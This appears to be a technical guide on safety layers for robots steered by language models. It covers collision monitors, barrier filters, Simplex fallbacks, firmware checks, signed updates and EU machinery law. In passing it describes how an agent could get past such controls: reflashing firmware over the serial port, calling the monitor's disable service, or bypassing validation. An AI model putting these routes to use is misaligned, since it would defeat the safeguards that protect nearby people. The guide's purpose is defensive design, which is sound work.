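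These distances assume the obstacle stays still. A person walking towards the robot at 1.2 m/s covers almost a metre in the 0.8 seconds the robot needs to stop from 0.30 m/s, so the robot has to detect the person about 1.1 m away to stop before they meet. If the robot were moving at 1.5 m/s, it would have to detect the person 6.4 m away.

Much of the delay can come from waiting for data. A lidar that scans ten times a second may detect a person up to 0.1 seconds late. Processing the data is quick. Nav2 gives typical times of 4 to 5 milliseconds for a laser scan with 360 points, and 4 to 20 milliseconds for a cloud of 24,000 points.

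### Zones around the robot

Nav2 includes a runtime monitor, the Collision Monitor, which changes velocity messages on their way to the wheels. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node*, the developer draws zones around the robot, and obstacle readings inside a zone trigger one of four responses:

- Stop: the robot stands still until the obstacle has left the zone.
- Slowdown: the monitor reduces the speed to a set fraction.
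- Limit: the monitor caps the speed at a set value.
- Approach: the monitor estimates the time to a collision and lowers the speed to keep that time above a minimum, by default 2 seconds. With a gap of 0.4 m, the robot may drive at 0.20 m/s.

Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* gives an example with a stop zone reaching 0.4 m ahead and a slowdown zone reaching 0.6 m, both measured from the origin of the robot's coordinate frame. If the hypothetical robot is 0.4 m long and the origin is at its centre, the stop zone extends 0.20 m beyond its front edge. That is enough distance to stop from 0.30 m/s. At 1.5 m/s, once an obstacle entered the slowdown zone, the robot would cover most of the distance to it during the delay and hit it at about 1.47 m/s.

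Developers can therefore define longer zones for higher speeds. The documentation bases the choice of zone on the commanded velocity in one place and on the current velocity in another. If the zone follows the commanded velocity and a program lowers its command from 1.5 to 0.1 m/s, the zone shrinks at once, although the robot needs 2.8 seconds to slow down.

Several settings also decide what the monitor can miss:

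- Old data: by default, the monitor stops the robot once a sensor has sent nothing for 2 seconds. At 0.30 m/s, the robot covers 0.6 m in that time. The tutorial's setting of 5 seconds allows 1.5 m, while a fuller example in the documentation uses 0.2 seconds for the laser scanner.
- Thin objects: a zone triggers at four readings by default. A lidar with one beam per degree has beams about 9 mm apart at half a metre, so a chair leg 2 cm wide produces only two or three. It reliably produces four only within about 0.29 m.
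- Height: for point clouds, the monitor by default ignores everything below 5 cm and above 50 cm, which leaves out most table tops.

The monitor changes the velocity but does not cancel the `drive` goal, so the robot may set off again as soon as the person steps aside. The action server could abort any goal that has made no progress for a few seconds, which would force the model to look at the scene again.

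According to Nav2's documentation, the monitor must be the last program in the chain that publishes to `cmd_vel`. On the invented robot, the `drive` action server and Nav2's controller would both send their velocities to the monitor's input topic, and only the monitor would have permission to publish to `cmd_vel`. The limiter that caps both programs at 0.30 m/s belongs just before the monitor. The monitor's limit zones can't replace this cap, because they act only when an obstacle is inside them. The monitor also has a service that turns it off, for example while the robot is docked. The model must not be able to call this service.

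The Collision Monitor runs on an ordinary processor and has no safety certification. Nav2 offers it to people who do not have safety-rated laser scanners and controllers, or who want to use other sensors.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function slows the robot gradually as it nears a limit. It is a number, h, that is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the invented robot, h can be the distance to a wall minus the smallest distance allowed. The filter permits only commands that satisfy:

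dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and the gain α sets how fast h may fall. The smaller h gets, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all. When the robot drives straight at a wall, h falls at the robot's speed, so the rule becomes v ≤ α·h. With the wall 0.50 m away, a minimum of 0.35 m and a gain of 1 per second, the permitted speed is 1 × (0.50 − 0.35) = 0.15 m/s. A command for 0.10 m/s passes unchanged, and one for 0.30 m/s becomes 0.15. At 0.40 m from the wall, the robot may drive at only 0.05 m/s. (Nav2's approach response amounts to the same rule with a minimum distance of zero and a gain of 0.5.)

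An arm has to obey such a rule at many points along its body at once. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command that satisfies every rule and differs least from the requested one. This can change the direction of a movement as well as its speed.

Proofs show that the system then stays within the limit, but only under conditions that a real robot meets imperfectly:

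- Sensing: if the lidar overestimates the distance by 0.10 m, the robot approaches to 0.25 m instead of 0.35.
- Accuracy of the robot model: the robot has to follow the commanded speed. As it nears the wall, the permitted speed falls at a rate of α·v. With a gain of 1, that is at most 0.30 m/s² at the schema's top speed, and the robot can brake at 0.5. With a gain of 3, it would have to brake at 0.9 m/s².
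- Delay: at 0.15 m/s, a reading that is 0.2 seconds old puts the wall 3 cm too far away.
- A permitted command: suppose the 0.50 m is the distance to a person who is approaching at 0.5 m/s. The rule becomes v ≤ 0.15 − 0.5, so the robot must reverse at 0.35 m/s. If its limit in reverse is 0.30 m/s, no permitted command exists and the filter needs a fallback.

### Fewer collisions, but not always more finished tasks

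Two experiments from September 2026 added barrier filters to π0.5, a vision-language-action model. These models turn camera images and an instruction directly into a stream of small movements. The filter has to check each movement because the model makes no calls like `drive` that could be validated.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that protected one object per run, such as a glass near the arm's path. A vision-language model named the object, and other software enclosed it in an ellipsoid and tracked it as it moved. The filter adjusted the commanded motion twenty times a second to keep the gripper, wrist and forearm away from the object.

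Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protected the whole arm and anything it held. Their filter calculates h from a map of occupied space, so that h is zero at obstacle surfaces and positive elsewhere. The table shows results with and without each filter.

| Test | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed | Completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, simulation, average of six conditions | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
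| Agarwal, real arm, 16 runs each | 11 → 3 | 13 → 11 | Not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation, all tasks | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation, tasks that vary the target object | 73.2% → 5.8% | 49.5% → 39.0% | 20.8% → 38.2% |

The two sets of percentages are not comparable because the experimenters counted collisions differently. In Agarwal's simulation, a run counted as a collision if the object moved by more than a millimetre, even if the arm had not touched it. If only runs with contact are counted, the filter reduced collisions from 53.9% to 13.2%.

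In many of the runs where the filter prevented a collision, the arm did not finish its task. With a version of Agarwal's filter, the share of runs in which the arm avoided a stationary protected object but did not finish rose from 1.5% to 21.9%. In the tasks that varied the target object, Wilkinson and colleagues attribute failures to the model trying to pick up objects that the filter kept it from touching. The filter correctly blocked those attempts, but it could not correct the model's choice of object.

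The robot had a third as many collisions with VLPSA as with an earlier filter, which guarded only the arm's hand against a single obstacle, but it did not complete more tasks safely. It completed 52.1% of tasks without a collision using VLPSA and 54.4% using the earlier filter, a difference within the margin of error.

Agarwal also measured how much the filter's performance depends on the object's recorded position. When the object moved 30 cm away, the arm collided in 46.0% of runs without the filter and in 30.3% with a filter that kept the starting position. The rate fell to 22.4% with tracking and to 18.4% with the exact shape and motion, which a real robot would not have. In six of the 624 runs, the vision-language model named the wrong object, so the filter guarded that object instead.

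Wilkinson and colleagues recorded one continuous trial on a real arm, which twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept entering its workspace. The value of h stayed positive throughout. This shows the filter can run fast enough on hardware, but one trial is little evidence of how often it would fail.

### Handing control to a simpler program

The Simplex architecture takes control away from an untrusted program, rather than editing its commands as a barrier filter does. *GURU* (2026) credits the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts: a capable but untrusted controller, a simple safe one, and a monitor that chooses between them. The safe controller can be much less capable, because engineers must be able to analyse and predict its behaviour.

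The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still recover. If the invented robot's safe controller only brakes, the stopping distance determines when to switch. With a minimum distance of 0.35 m and a speed of 0.30 m/s, the monitor must switch 0.50 m from the wall. If it checks every 50 milliseconds, it must allow another 1.5 cm for the distance the robot covers between checks. Until the switch, the robot may drive at full speed, whereas the barrier filter with a gain of 1 would start to slow it at 0.65 m.

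The monitor needs the robot's state but not an explanation of the untrusted controller's decisions. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internals are unavailable, including most language models that developers reach through an API.

Nesti and colleagues tested the architecture on a rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that falls unless a motor keeps it balanced. The pendulum's safe controller therefore has to keep the motor running to balance the pole. They calculated a set of states from which this controller can recover, and the monitor uses the boundary of that set to determine when to switch to it. For the rover, they set limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles instead, because equations can't easily cover every danger it might meet. The safety programs ran separately from the neural networks on the same chip, so they could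 take over if a network's output came too late.

Frequent switching can make a robot unstable, so a monitor that takes control at 0.50 m might return it only when the path is clear for 0.70 m. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that the untrusted controller can operate only where engineers have certified that the safe one can recover. If engineers can certify only a few states, the monitor will take over often and unnecessarily. In the paper's tests with mobile robots, the switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The delay in the stopping formula has to include the worst-case decision time.

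*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to a mobile robot steered by a language model. The software uses recorded movements to calculate a region containing every position the robot could reach under the model's plan. If that region overlaps an obstacle, the software tries to adjust the plan. If it can't do so in time, the robot returns to the previous safe plan. The guarantee assumes that obstacles do not move, that the robot detects all of them instantly, and that it can brake to a stop and stay there. The previous plan may no longer be safe near people, because they move.

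### When stopping is dangerous

For the invented robot on a level floor, stopping is usually a good fallback. If a drone stops its motors 2 m above the ground, it hits the ground at about 6.3 m/s and may land on someone, so its fallback has to be hovering or a controlled landing. Hovering needs a working position estimate and enough charge, so the monitor has to switch to landing before the battery is too low to land.

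A carried load can make hard braking dangerous. A box standing on the robot starts to tip when the deceleration exceeds g·w/(2c), where g is 9.81 m/s², w is the width of the box in the direction of travel and c is the height of its centre of gravity. For a box 0.2 m wide with its centre of gravity 0.5 m up, the limit is about 2 m/s². The robot's normal braking at 0.5 m/s² is safe, but an emergency brake at 3 m/s² would tip the box over. For an open pot of soup, the developer might halve the normal braking rate to 0.25 m/s². This increases the stopping distance at 0.30 m/s from 0.15 to 0.24 m, so the monitor has to react earlier.

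An arm that stops may keep pressing on a trapped hand, and one that lets go may drop what it is holding. Moving away can also fail. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a case where an arm was between two obstacles and its filter steered it away from one and into the other. With a single obstacle, the arm sometimes jittered in front of it without finishing the task.

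The developer therefore has to decide in advance what happens when the filter finds no permitted command. Agarwal's filter logs the event and executes the original command, which leaves the arm unprotected in those cases, so Agarwal treats the reduction in collisions as a measured result, not a guarantee. Liang's *A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics* proposes holding position, slowing down, hovering or making an emergency stop, depending on the robot.

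### Short movements between observations

Developers can also limit how long the robot acts on one decision. In *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, from October 2026, a program called Agent2Act executes a model's action for a limited period, then gives the model a new observation and asks for the next decision. If the invented robot acted for 0.5 seconds per decision, it would travel at most 0.15 m each time at 0.30 m/s. It would still need a monitor, because a person can step in front of it during that time.

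The evaluation ran four models on simulated tasks. They scored 86 to 99% on following instructions but only 39 to 47% on general manipulation, such as pouring and opening doors. The models on the same leaderboard that were trained for robots scored 63 to 66% on manipulation. New observations did not fix every error. All four models scored zero on a bowl-stacking task, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps.

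Short periods also made the robot slow. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra, the full system completed nine of ten tasks, averaging 16.7 decisions and 32.5 minutes per task, or about two minutes per decision. When *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* removed the report comparing each requested movement with the actual one, the model completed eight tasks and averaged 35.6 decisions per task. The one-task difference could be chance, but the extra decisions suggest that the model needs feedback on what its last command achieved.

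A stricter check before each movement involved a similar trade-off. Agent2Act normally rejects arm positions that the robot cannot reach exactly. When it used the nearest reachable position instead, the model completed all ten tasks but needed 46.9 decisions on average, because it had to correct the differences.

A new observation is useful only if the model can read it. When frames were missing, the lens was partly covered or the image was noisy, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for following instructions fell from 96% to 18%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell from 97% to 76%. The evaluation measured completed tasks, not collisions, and did not compare periods of different lengths, so it doesn't show how much safety the short periods add.

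### Enforcement that runs beside the model

*A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, a post by Julio on the ROS community's forum, presents xZane as a system that keeps enforcing limits after a command has passed. Julio says that one layer checks each proposed action against the device's declared limits, and that a separate layer reads only live measurements and can stop the device without the model or the rest of xZane being able to override it. If a device already has a certified emergency stop, xZane is supposed to build on it. Julio reports running the software on a wheeled ROS 2 robot, a television and a robot vacuum, but gives no failure rates to support the claims.

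Another developer replied that anyone building such a system should publish how often it interrupts harmless work, and said their own safety test triggers in about 4% of harmless runs. At that rate, a robot making 50 deliveries a day would stop needlessly about twice a day. Julio answered that xZane's measurement layer can cause a needless stop only when a sensor falsely detects a hazard, for example because of dust, glare or a reflective surface. But a correct reading can also cause one if the stop zone is wider than the robot's path and includes a chair beside the path.

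## Limits in the microcontroller and the motor drive

The tool server, the action server and the runtime monitor all run on ordinary computers, which can crash, run out of memory or give the wrong program shell access. The microcontroller is a separate computer that runs one small program, so a speed limit in its firmware still holds when the larger computer freezes. The limit also applies to commands from every sender, including Nav2, a forgotten test script and a model that has bypassed the validation layer.

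Not every robot has such a limit. *AI-Powered Large Language Model Framework for Natural Language Robot Control (LLM-NLRC)* (Moghadam, 2026) describes ARIA, a classroom robot that takes typed instructions through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A schema caps the speed at 0.3 m/s and each movement at 3.0 seconds, so one command can move the robot at most 0.9 m. The web interface checks these limits and publishes the command through a message broker. A computer on the robot receives the command and passes the speed to a motor board built around a 32U4 microcontroller.

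Moghadam describes no limit check on the robot itself. Without one, any program that can publish to the broker's command topic could send a speed above the limit. If the onboard computer crashed during a movement, only a timeout in the motor board could stop the wheels. Repeating the two comparisons in the motor board would take a few lines of code.

### A ten-byte speed message

On the invented robot, speed commands reach the microcontroller twenty times a second over a serial cable, which carries one byte after another. A message for 0.15 m/s could look like this, with the bytes in hexadecimal:

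| Field | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `AA` | A message begins here |
| Length | `06` | Six bytes follow before the checksum |
| Command code | `01` | Set the speed (`02` would mean stop) |
| Sequence number | `2A` | Message 42, one more than the last |
| Speed | `96 00` | 150 mm/s, low byte first |
| Duration | `FA 00` | Hold this speed for at most 250 ms |
| Checksum | Two bytes | Calculated from the length, command code, sequence number, speed and duration |

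The speed is a signed 16-bit integer, which holds whole numbers from -32,768 to 32,767, with negative values for reverse. An integer cannot be NaN, so that problem does not arise here. At 115,200 bits per second, a common rate for serial links, the message takes about 0.9 milliseconds to send.

The firmware holds the speed for the given duration unless a newer command arrives. It rejects durations over 250 ms, so a sender can set a shorter limit but not a longer one.

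### From received bytes to a motor signal

The firmware takes each message through these steps:

1. Framing: it discards bytes until it finds `AA`, then reads the length and refuses anything other than 6. It abandons a message that is still incomplete after a few milliseconds.
2. Checksum: it recalculates the checksum and discards the message if the result differs.
3. Command: it refuses any code it does not know.
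4. Sequence: it ignores a message with the same number as the last one.
5. Range: the speed must be between -300 and 300 mm/s, and the duration between 1 and 250 ms.
6. State: it refuses to move if the emergency stop is active or an earlier fault needs a reset. It accepts a stop command in any state.
7. Acceleration limit: it moves its target towards the requested speed by at most 0.5 mm/s per millisecond, which is 0.5 m/s². Reaching 150 mm/s from rest takes 0.3 seconds.
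8. Output: it compares the target with the measured wheel speed and adjusts the motor voltage, by switching the supply on and off thousands of times a second and varying the share of time it is on.

Small mistakes in these steps can undo the protection. If the firmware accepts a length of 200 without checking it and copies that many bytes into a 16-byte buffer, it overwrites adjacent memory, which might hold the speed limit. If it stores speeds only in whole mm/s, the step of 0.5 mm/s can round down to zero, and the robot then neither speeds up nor brakes.

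The start byte can also appear inside a message, since a speed of 170 mm/s is encoded as `AA 00`. Firmware that starts reading partway through such a message may treat the `AA` as the start of a new one. The bytes that follow will rarely form a valid length and checksum, so the firmware usually recovers within a message or two. Many protocols avoid the ambiguity with byte stuffing, in which the sender replaces any start byte inside the message with a two-byte code.

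A refused message must not restart the timer that limits how long the robot holds its speed. Otherwise a faulty program that requested 1.5 m/s twenty times a second would keep the robot moving indefinitely at the last valid speed.

### What a checksum detects

Electrical noise from the motors can flip bits on the cable. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) detects most such damage. The sender treats the message as one binary number, divides it by a fixed number using arithmetic without carries, and appends the remainder. The receiver repeats the division. On a message this short, the common 16-bit version, CRC-16-CCITT, detects every error of one, two or three flipped bits, and any damage confined to 16 consecutive bits. Random bytes pass about once in 65,536 attempts.

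Adding up the bytes is simpler but weaker. If a bug swaps the two speed bytes, `96 00` becomes `00 96`, which the firmware reads as -27,136 mm/s. The sum stays the same, so the check would not detect the swap.

A CRC doesn't prove who sent a message, because the calculation uses no secret. A script that can open the serial port can calculate a correct checksum for any speed command. The CRC protects only against accidental corruption, although a comparison table in micro-ROS's *Micro XRCE-DDS compared to rosserial* lists it under "security".

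The message needs an authentication code to prove who sent it. This code is a number calculated from the message and a secret key that both ends hold. The sequence number would also have to be longer. At twenty messages a second, a one-byte number repeats every 12.8 seconds, so an attacker could record a message and replay it when its number is next due. A four-byte number takes almost seven years to repeat.

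This is worthwhile on a radio link or a cable that several devices share. On a short cable inside the robot, it adds little if the key is stored on the same computer as the agent, since a program that can take over the port can probably read the key too. Running the agent on a different computer from the one with the serial port is more effective.

### A speed that turns negative

Suppose a program converts metres to millimetres twice. As the robot speeds up from rest, a target of 0.04 m/s becomes 40 and then 40,000. That exceeds the largest signed 16-bit integer, and a forced conversion typically subtracts 65,536:

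40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536

The commanded speed is now 25.5 m/s backwards. If the firmware checks only whether the speed is above 300 mm/s, it accepts the command, and the robot reverses as fast as its motors allow. If the firmware clamps the speed, the robot reverses at 0.30 m/s. Clamping can be reasonable for a speed slightly over the limit, but refusing the command is safer here because a number this far out of range is not a reliable indication of the intended direction.

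Even a complete range check in the firmware can come too late. With the same bug, a target of 0.131 m/s becomes 131,000, and the conversion subtracts 65,536 twice, leaving -72. This is a permitted speed, so the robot creeps backwards and no later check can tell that anything went wrong. The sending program therefore has to check the range before it converts the number:

```c
// Too late: 131000 has already become -72
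int16_t speed = (int16_t)requested;
if (speed < -300 || speed > 300) return REFUSED;

// Check first, then convert
if (!(requested >= -300 && requested <= 300)) return REFUSED;
int16_t speed = (int16_t)requested;
```

Whether a developer notices the bug depends partly on the language. Python's `struct.pack` raises an error if 40,000 does not fit, while the numerical library NumPy converts an array containing that value to 16-bit integers without a warning.

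Firmware developers sometimes shorten the check to `abs(speed) > 300`. On a chip with 16-bit arithmetic, such as the 32U4, this can fail for one value, -32,768. Its positive counterpart does not fit in 16 bits, so `abs` typically returns -32,768 again, and the check accepts it because it is not greater than 300. Comparing `speed` with 300 and -300 separately avoids the problem.

### When messages stop arriving

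If the action server crashes or the cable comes loose, the firmware starts to brake when the duration in the last message runs out, after at most 0.25 seconds. This timeout is the robot's watchdog. At 0.30 m/s, the robot travels up to 0.075 m before braking starts and, by the stopping-distance formula, another 0.09 m while braking, for a total of up to about 0.165 m.

Reducing the timeout from 0.25 to 0.10 seconds would shorten the stopping distance by 0.045 m, but messages are due every 0.05 seconds, so two late ones in a row would make the robot brake and set off again. The 0.25-second timeout allows for about four. The speed cap affects stopping distance more than the exact timeout does, because at 1.5 m/s with the same 0.25-second timeout, the robot would travel a total of 2.6 m before stopping.

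A watchdog detects only missing messages. On many computers, one part of a program calculates the speed while another sends it. If the first part hangs, the second may keep sending the last speed, perhaps with a new sequence number each time. The program should therefore send a message only when it has a newly calculated speed.

The firmware can hang as well. Most microcontrollers contain a hardware watchdog, a timer that restarts the chip unless the firmware keeps resetting it. The main control loop should reset the timer at the end of each pass, because a separate routine that runs on a clock may keep resetting it after the main loop has stopped. The chip does not control its output pins while it restarts, so a resistor on the circuit board should hold the motor driver's "enable" line in the off state.

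### Direct serial commands and micro-ROS

A developer can use micro-ROS, which brings ROS 2 to microcontrollers, instead of inventing a message format. Its default communication software, described in *Micro XRCE-DDS*, has two parts: a small client library on the microcontroller and a bridge program on a larger computer that exchanges ROS 2 messages on the client's behalf. micro-ROS calls the bridge an "agent", but it is unrelated to language-model agents. The microcontroller can then subscribe to `cmd_vel` much as any other ROS 2 program would.

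The client needs under 75 kB of permanent storage and around 3 kB of working memory for a program that publishes and receives messages of about 512 bytes. The full micro-ROS software needs more, and Vulcanexus' *micro-ROS Documentation* lists its target as 32-bit chips with at least 32 kB of working memory. The 32U4 on ARIA's motor board is an 8-bit chip with 2.5 kB, so it could not run micro-ROS.

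Over a serial cable, micro-ROS adds 7 bytes to each message for a start flag, two addresses, a length and a CRC. Its protocol adds 12 more. A speed command sent as a Twist contains six 8-byte numbers, so the whole message is about 67 bytes.

| | Invented serial message | micro-ROS with a Twist |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 bytes | About 67 bytes |
| Time at 115,200 bits per second | 0.9 ms | 5.8 ms |
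| Speed format | Whole mm/s | Decimal number, which can be NaN |
| Code the developer writes | Both ends of the link | The part that handles a received message |
| Who can send a command | Any program that can open the port | Any program that can publish to the topic |

The extra five milliseconds are negligible next to the 250-millisecond watchdog timeout. The two options differ more in what the developer has to get right. micro-ROS supplies tested framing, including byte stuffing, and standard ROS 2 tools can record its commands. The invented format is short enough for one person to review completely, and it cannot express most of what a Twist message can contain, such as sideways or upward speed.

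micro-ROS also lets the developer choose between a reliable mode and a best-effort one. The reliable mode resends lost messages, which suits a change of settings. For speeds, best effort is usually better, because a repeated message could deliver a speed that is already out of date.

Neither route removes the need for the firmware's own checks. micro-ROS delivers a Twist of 1.5 m/s intact, but the developer still has to write the range check, the acceleration limit and the watchdog. The bridge acts for the microcontroller on the ROS 2 network, so the bridge's permissions on `cmd_vel` determine which commands get through. Any program that can open the serial port directly bypasses those permissions.

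### Keeping the firmware out of the agent's reach

The speed cap gives little protection if the agent's computer can replace the program that contains it. On many boards it can, because the same USB cable carries both commands and new firmware. On many Arduino-compatible boards with a 32U4, a program on the computer can restart the chip in its bootloader, which accepts new firmware, by opening the serial port at 1,200 bits per second and closing it again. An agent with a shell could replace the firmware this way while trying to fix a robot that seems too slow.

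Signed updates block unauthorized firmware. The manufacturer signs each firmware version with a secret key that is not stored on the robot, and the bootloader installs only firmware with a valid signature. The bootloader should also refuse versions older than the current one, since an attacker could otherwise reinstall a signed version with a known flaw. The developer also has to lock the bootloader and the chip's debugging connector, because either can provide a way around the signature check.

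A physical switch that disconnects the programming line is cheaper, and it stops anyone from installing firmware without touching the robot. But somebody has to visit every robot for every update, and may then leave the line connected. A company with hundreds of robots will probably prefer signatures, while a switch is enough for a single robot in a laboratory.

The limits need the same protection as the program. The simplest approach is to write 300 mm/s into the firmware as a constant and provide no command to change it. If the robot carries different loads, the developer could add a command that can lower the limit until the next restart but never raise it. The agent can use that command freely, because a mistake would only make the robot slower.

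From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), will make some of this a legal duty for manufacturers. They must protect safety-critical software against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must identify the safety software installed on it and collect evidence of any change, legitimate or not. A log of interventions and uploaded versions of safety software must stay available for five years after each upload. The regulation does not prescribe signatures or switches, so the manufacturer chooses the method.

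### Limits that need no software decision

Some limits work even if every program on the robot is wrong.

A current limit in the motor driver restricts how hard the motors can push, which the schema's speed range does not. Suppose the limit lets the wheels push with at most 30 N. Accelerating the 20 kg robot at 0.5 m/s² takes 10 N, which leaves 20 N, enough to climb a slope of nearly 6°, ignoring friction. If the robot traps somebody's foot against a wall, it presses with about 30 N after the initial impact. A lower limit would reduce that force but might leave the robot stuck at a door ramp.

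End stops protect parts with a limited range of travel, such as a lift that raises a tray. A switch at the end of the range cuts the motor's power in that direction, and a solid block behind it stops the lift if the switch fails. Engineers usually wire these switches so that current flows during normal operation and the switch interrupts it when the lift reaches the end. A broken wire also interrupts the current, so the lift stops.

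An emergency stop button does the same for the whole robot. Its contacts interrupt a circuit that the motors need in order to run. Under the Machinery Regulation, the stop command has to persist until someone deliberately releases the button, and releasing it may only permit a restart, not cause one. If a `drive` goal is still active on the invented robot when someone releases the button, the robot would set off immediately because the action server is still sending 150 mm/s. The firmware should therefore stay in its stopped state until a person gives a separate start command, and the action server should abort the old goal.

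Industrial motor drives, the units that supply power to motors, often have safety functions of their own. The standard IEC 61800-5-2 defines them, including these two:

- Safe torque off prevents the drive from supplying power that could turn the motor. It typically uses separate inputs that block the drive's power transistors directly, so it works even if the drive's main program has crashed.
- Safely limited speed monitors the motor's speed and triggers a stop if it exceeds a set value.

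Safe torque off does not brake the robot. If friction alone slowed the invented robot at 0.1 m/s², it would coast 0.45 m from 0.30 m/s, compared with 0.09 m under braking. On a ramp it might not stop at all. The same standard therefore defines safe stop 1, which brakes before removing the torque. A robot that works on slopes also needs a mechanical brake that engages when the power fails.

### What a safety rating adds

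The firmware's speed cap can fail in a way that a review of its code would not reveal. If the cable from the wheel sensors comes loose, the firmware reads a speed of zero and raises the voltage, as it would if the wheels were stuck. The robot then accelerates towards 1.5 m/s, even though the requested speed is still 150 mm/s and every check has passed.

The design of a safety-rated function has to account for faults like this. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades such functions from performance level "a" to "e". The required level depends on how serious an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. At level "d", a common requirement for industrial robots, the function may fail dangerously once every one million to ten million hours on average.

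Nobody can show this by testing alone. With the rule that the upper bound is about three divided by the number of trials without a failure, supporting a rate below one in a million hours would take three million hours, or about 340 years. Engineers instead calculate the rate from several properties of the design:

- Structure: at the level of redundancy called category 3, no single fault may disable the function. On the invented robot, two independent sensors could measure each wheel, with two processors comparing the results and either one able to cut the torque.
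- Component life: manufacturers supply figures for how long parts last before a dangerous failure.
- Self-tests: the circuit has to detect a certain share of its own faults before a second one occurs.
- Common causes: one event, such as overheating or a voltage spike, must not disable both channels.

The standard also sets requirements for how developers specify, write, test and change safety software. An ordinary validator meets none of these requirements. Even if it has no bugs, it runs on one processor alongside other programs, and nobody has calculated how often that computer fails dangerously. This is acceptable if people's safety does not depend on the validator. It can refuse bad commands and tell the model why, while a safety-rated function in the drive limits the speed.

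For industrial robots, ISO 10218 applies these ideas to functions such as emergency stops and speed limits. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including tools and surroundings. The 2025 edition makes the functional safety requirements more explicit than the 2011 edition and adds requirements on cybersecurity where it affects safety. The standard mainly covers industrial arms, so a small service robot like the one in the invented example would fall under other standards, but the reasoning about faults still applies.

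### Machine learning in safety functions under EU law

The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Part A of its Annex I lists six categories that face the strictest assessment, two of which concern machine learning. The first is safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The second is machinery with such systems built in, though the strictest assessment applies only to those systems. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, says third-party assessment is compulsory for all six categories.

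If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and operates with varying levels of autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Software-based safety systems must allow the recording of data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep available for a year, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. More generally, the manufacturer sets the limits of safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings where this could create a hazard. Letting a language model raise the robot's speed limit would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

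The regulation's definitions do not include "self-evolving". In *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery*, the testing company Intertek argues that even a model whose parameters no longer change may count as self-evolving if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. This is the interpretation of one company, which sells compliance services, but a manufacturer can't safely assume that freezing a model takes it out of the category.

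Much then depends on which component keeps people safe. The model arguably performs no safety function if rated sensors and the drive stop the invented robot whatever command the model sends. But a neural network does perform one if the robot relies on it to recognise a person and brake. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a Model Hardware Standard file limiting an arm's speed could be a regulated safety component. This is plausible, since the regulation counts some software as safety components. However, a file of fixed limits does not learn, so the two machine-learning categories would not obviously cover it.

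In July 2026 a European Union law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out that this should spare manufacturers a second assessment, and that the level of protection will depend on what the Commission writes.

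The Social Europe opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the wait as a two-year gap for workers. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The gap is real for matters such as the quality of training data, which the Machinery Regulation does not yet cover in the way the AI Act does. However, the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving safety functions, including the one on recording decisions, apply from January 2027. The AI Act's high-risk requirements for AI in other regulated products also start only on 2 August 2028, so the wait for machinery is not longer than the wait for those products.
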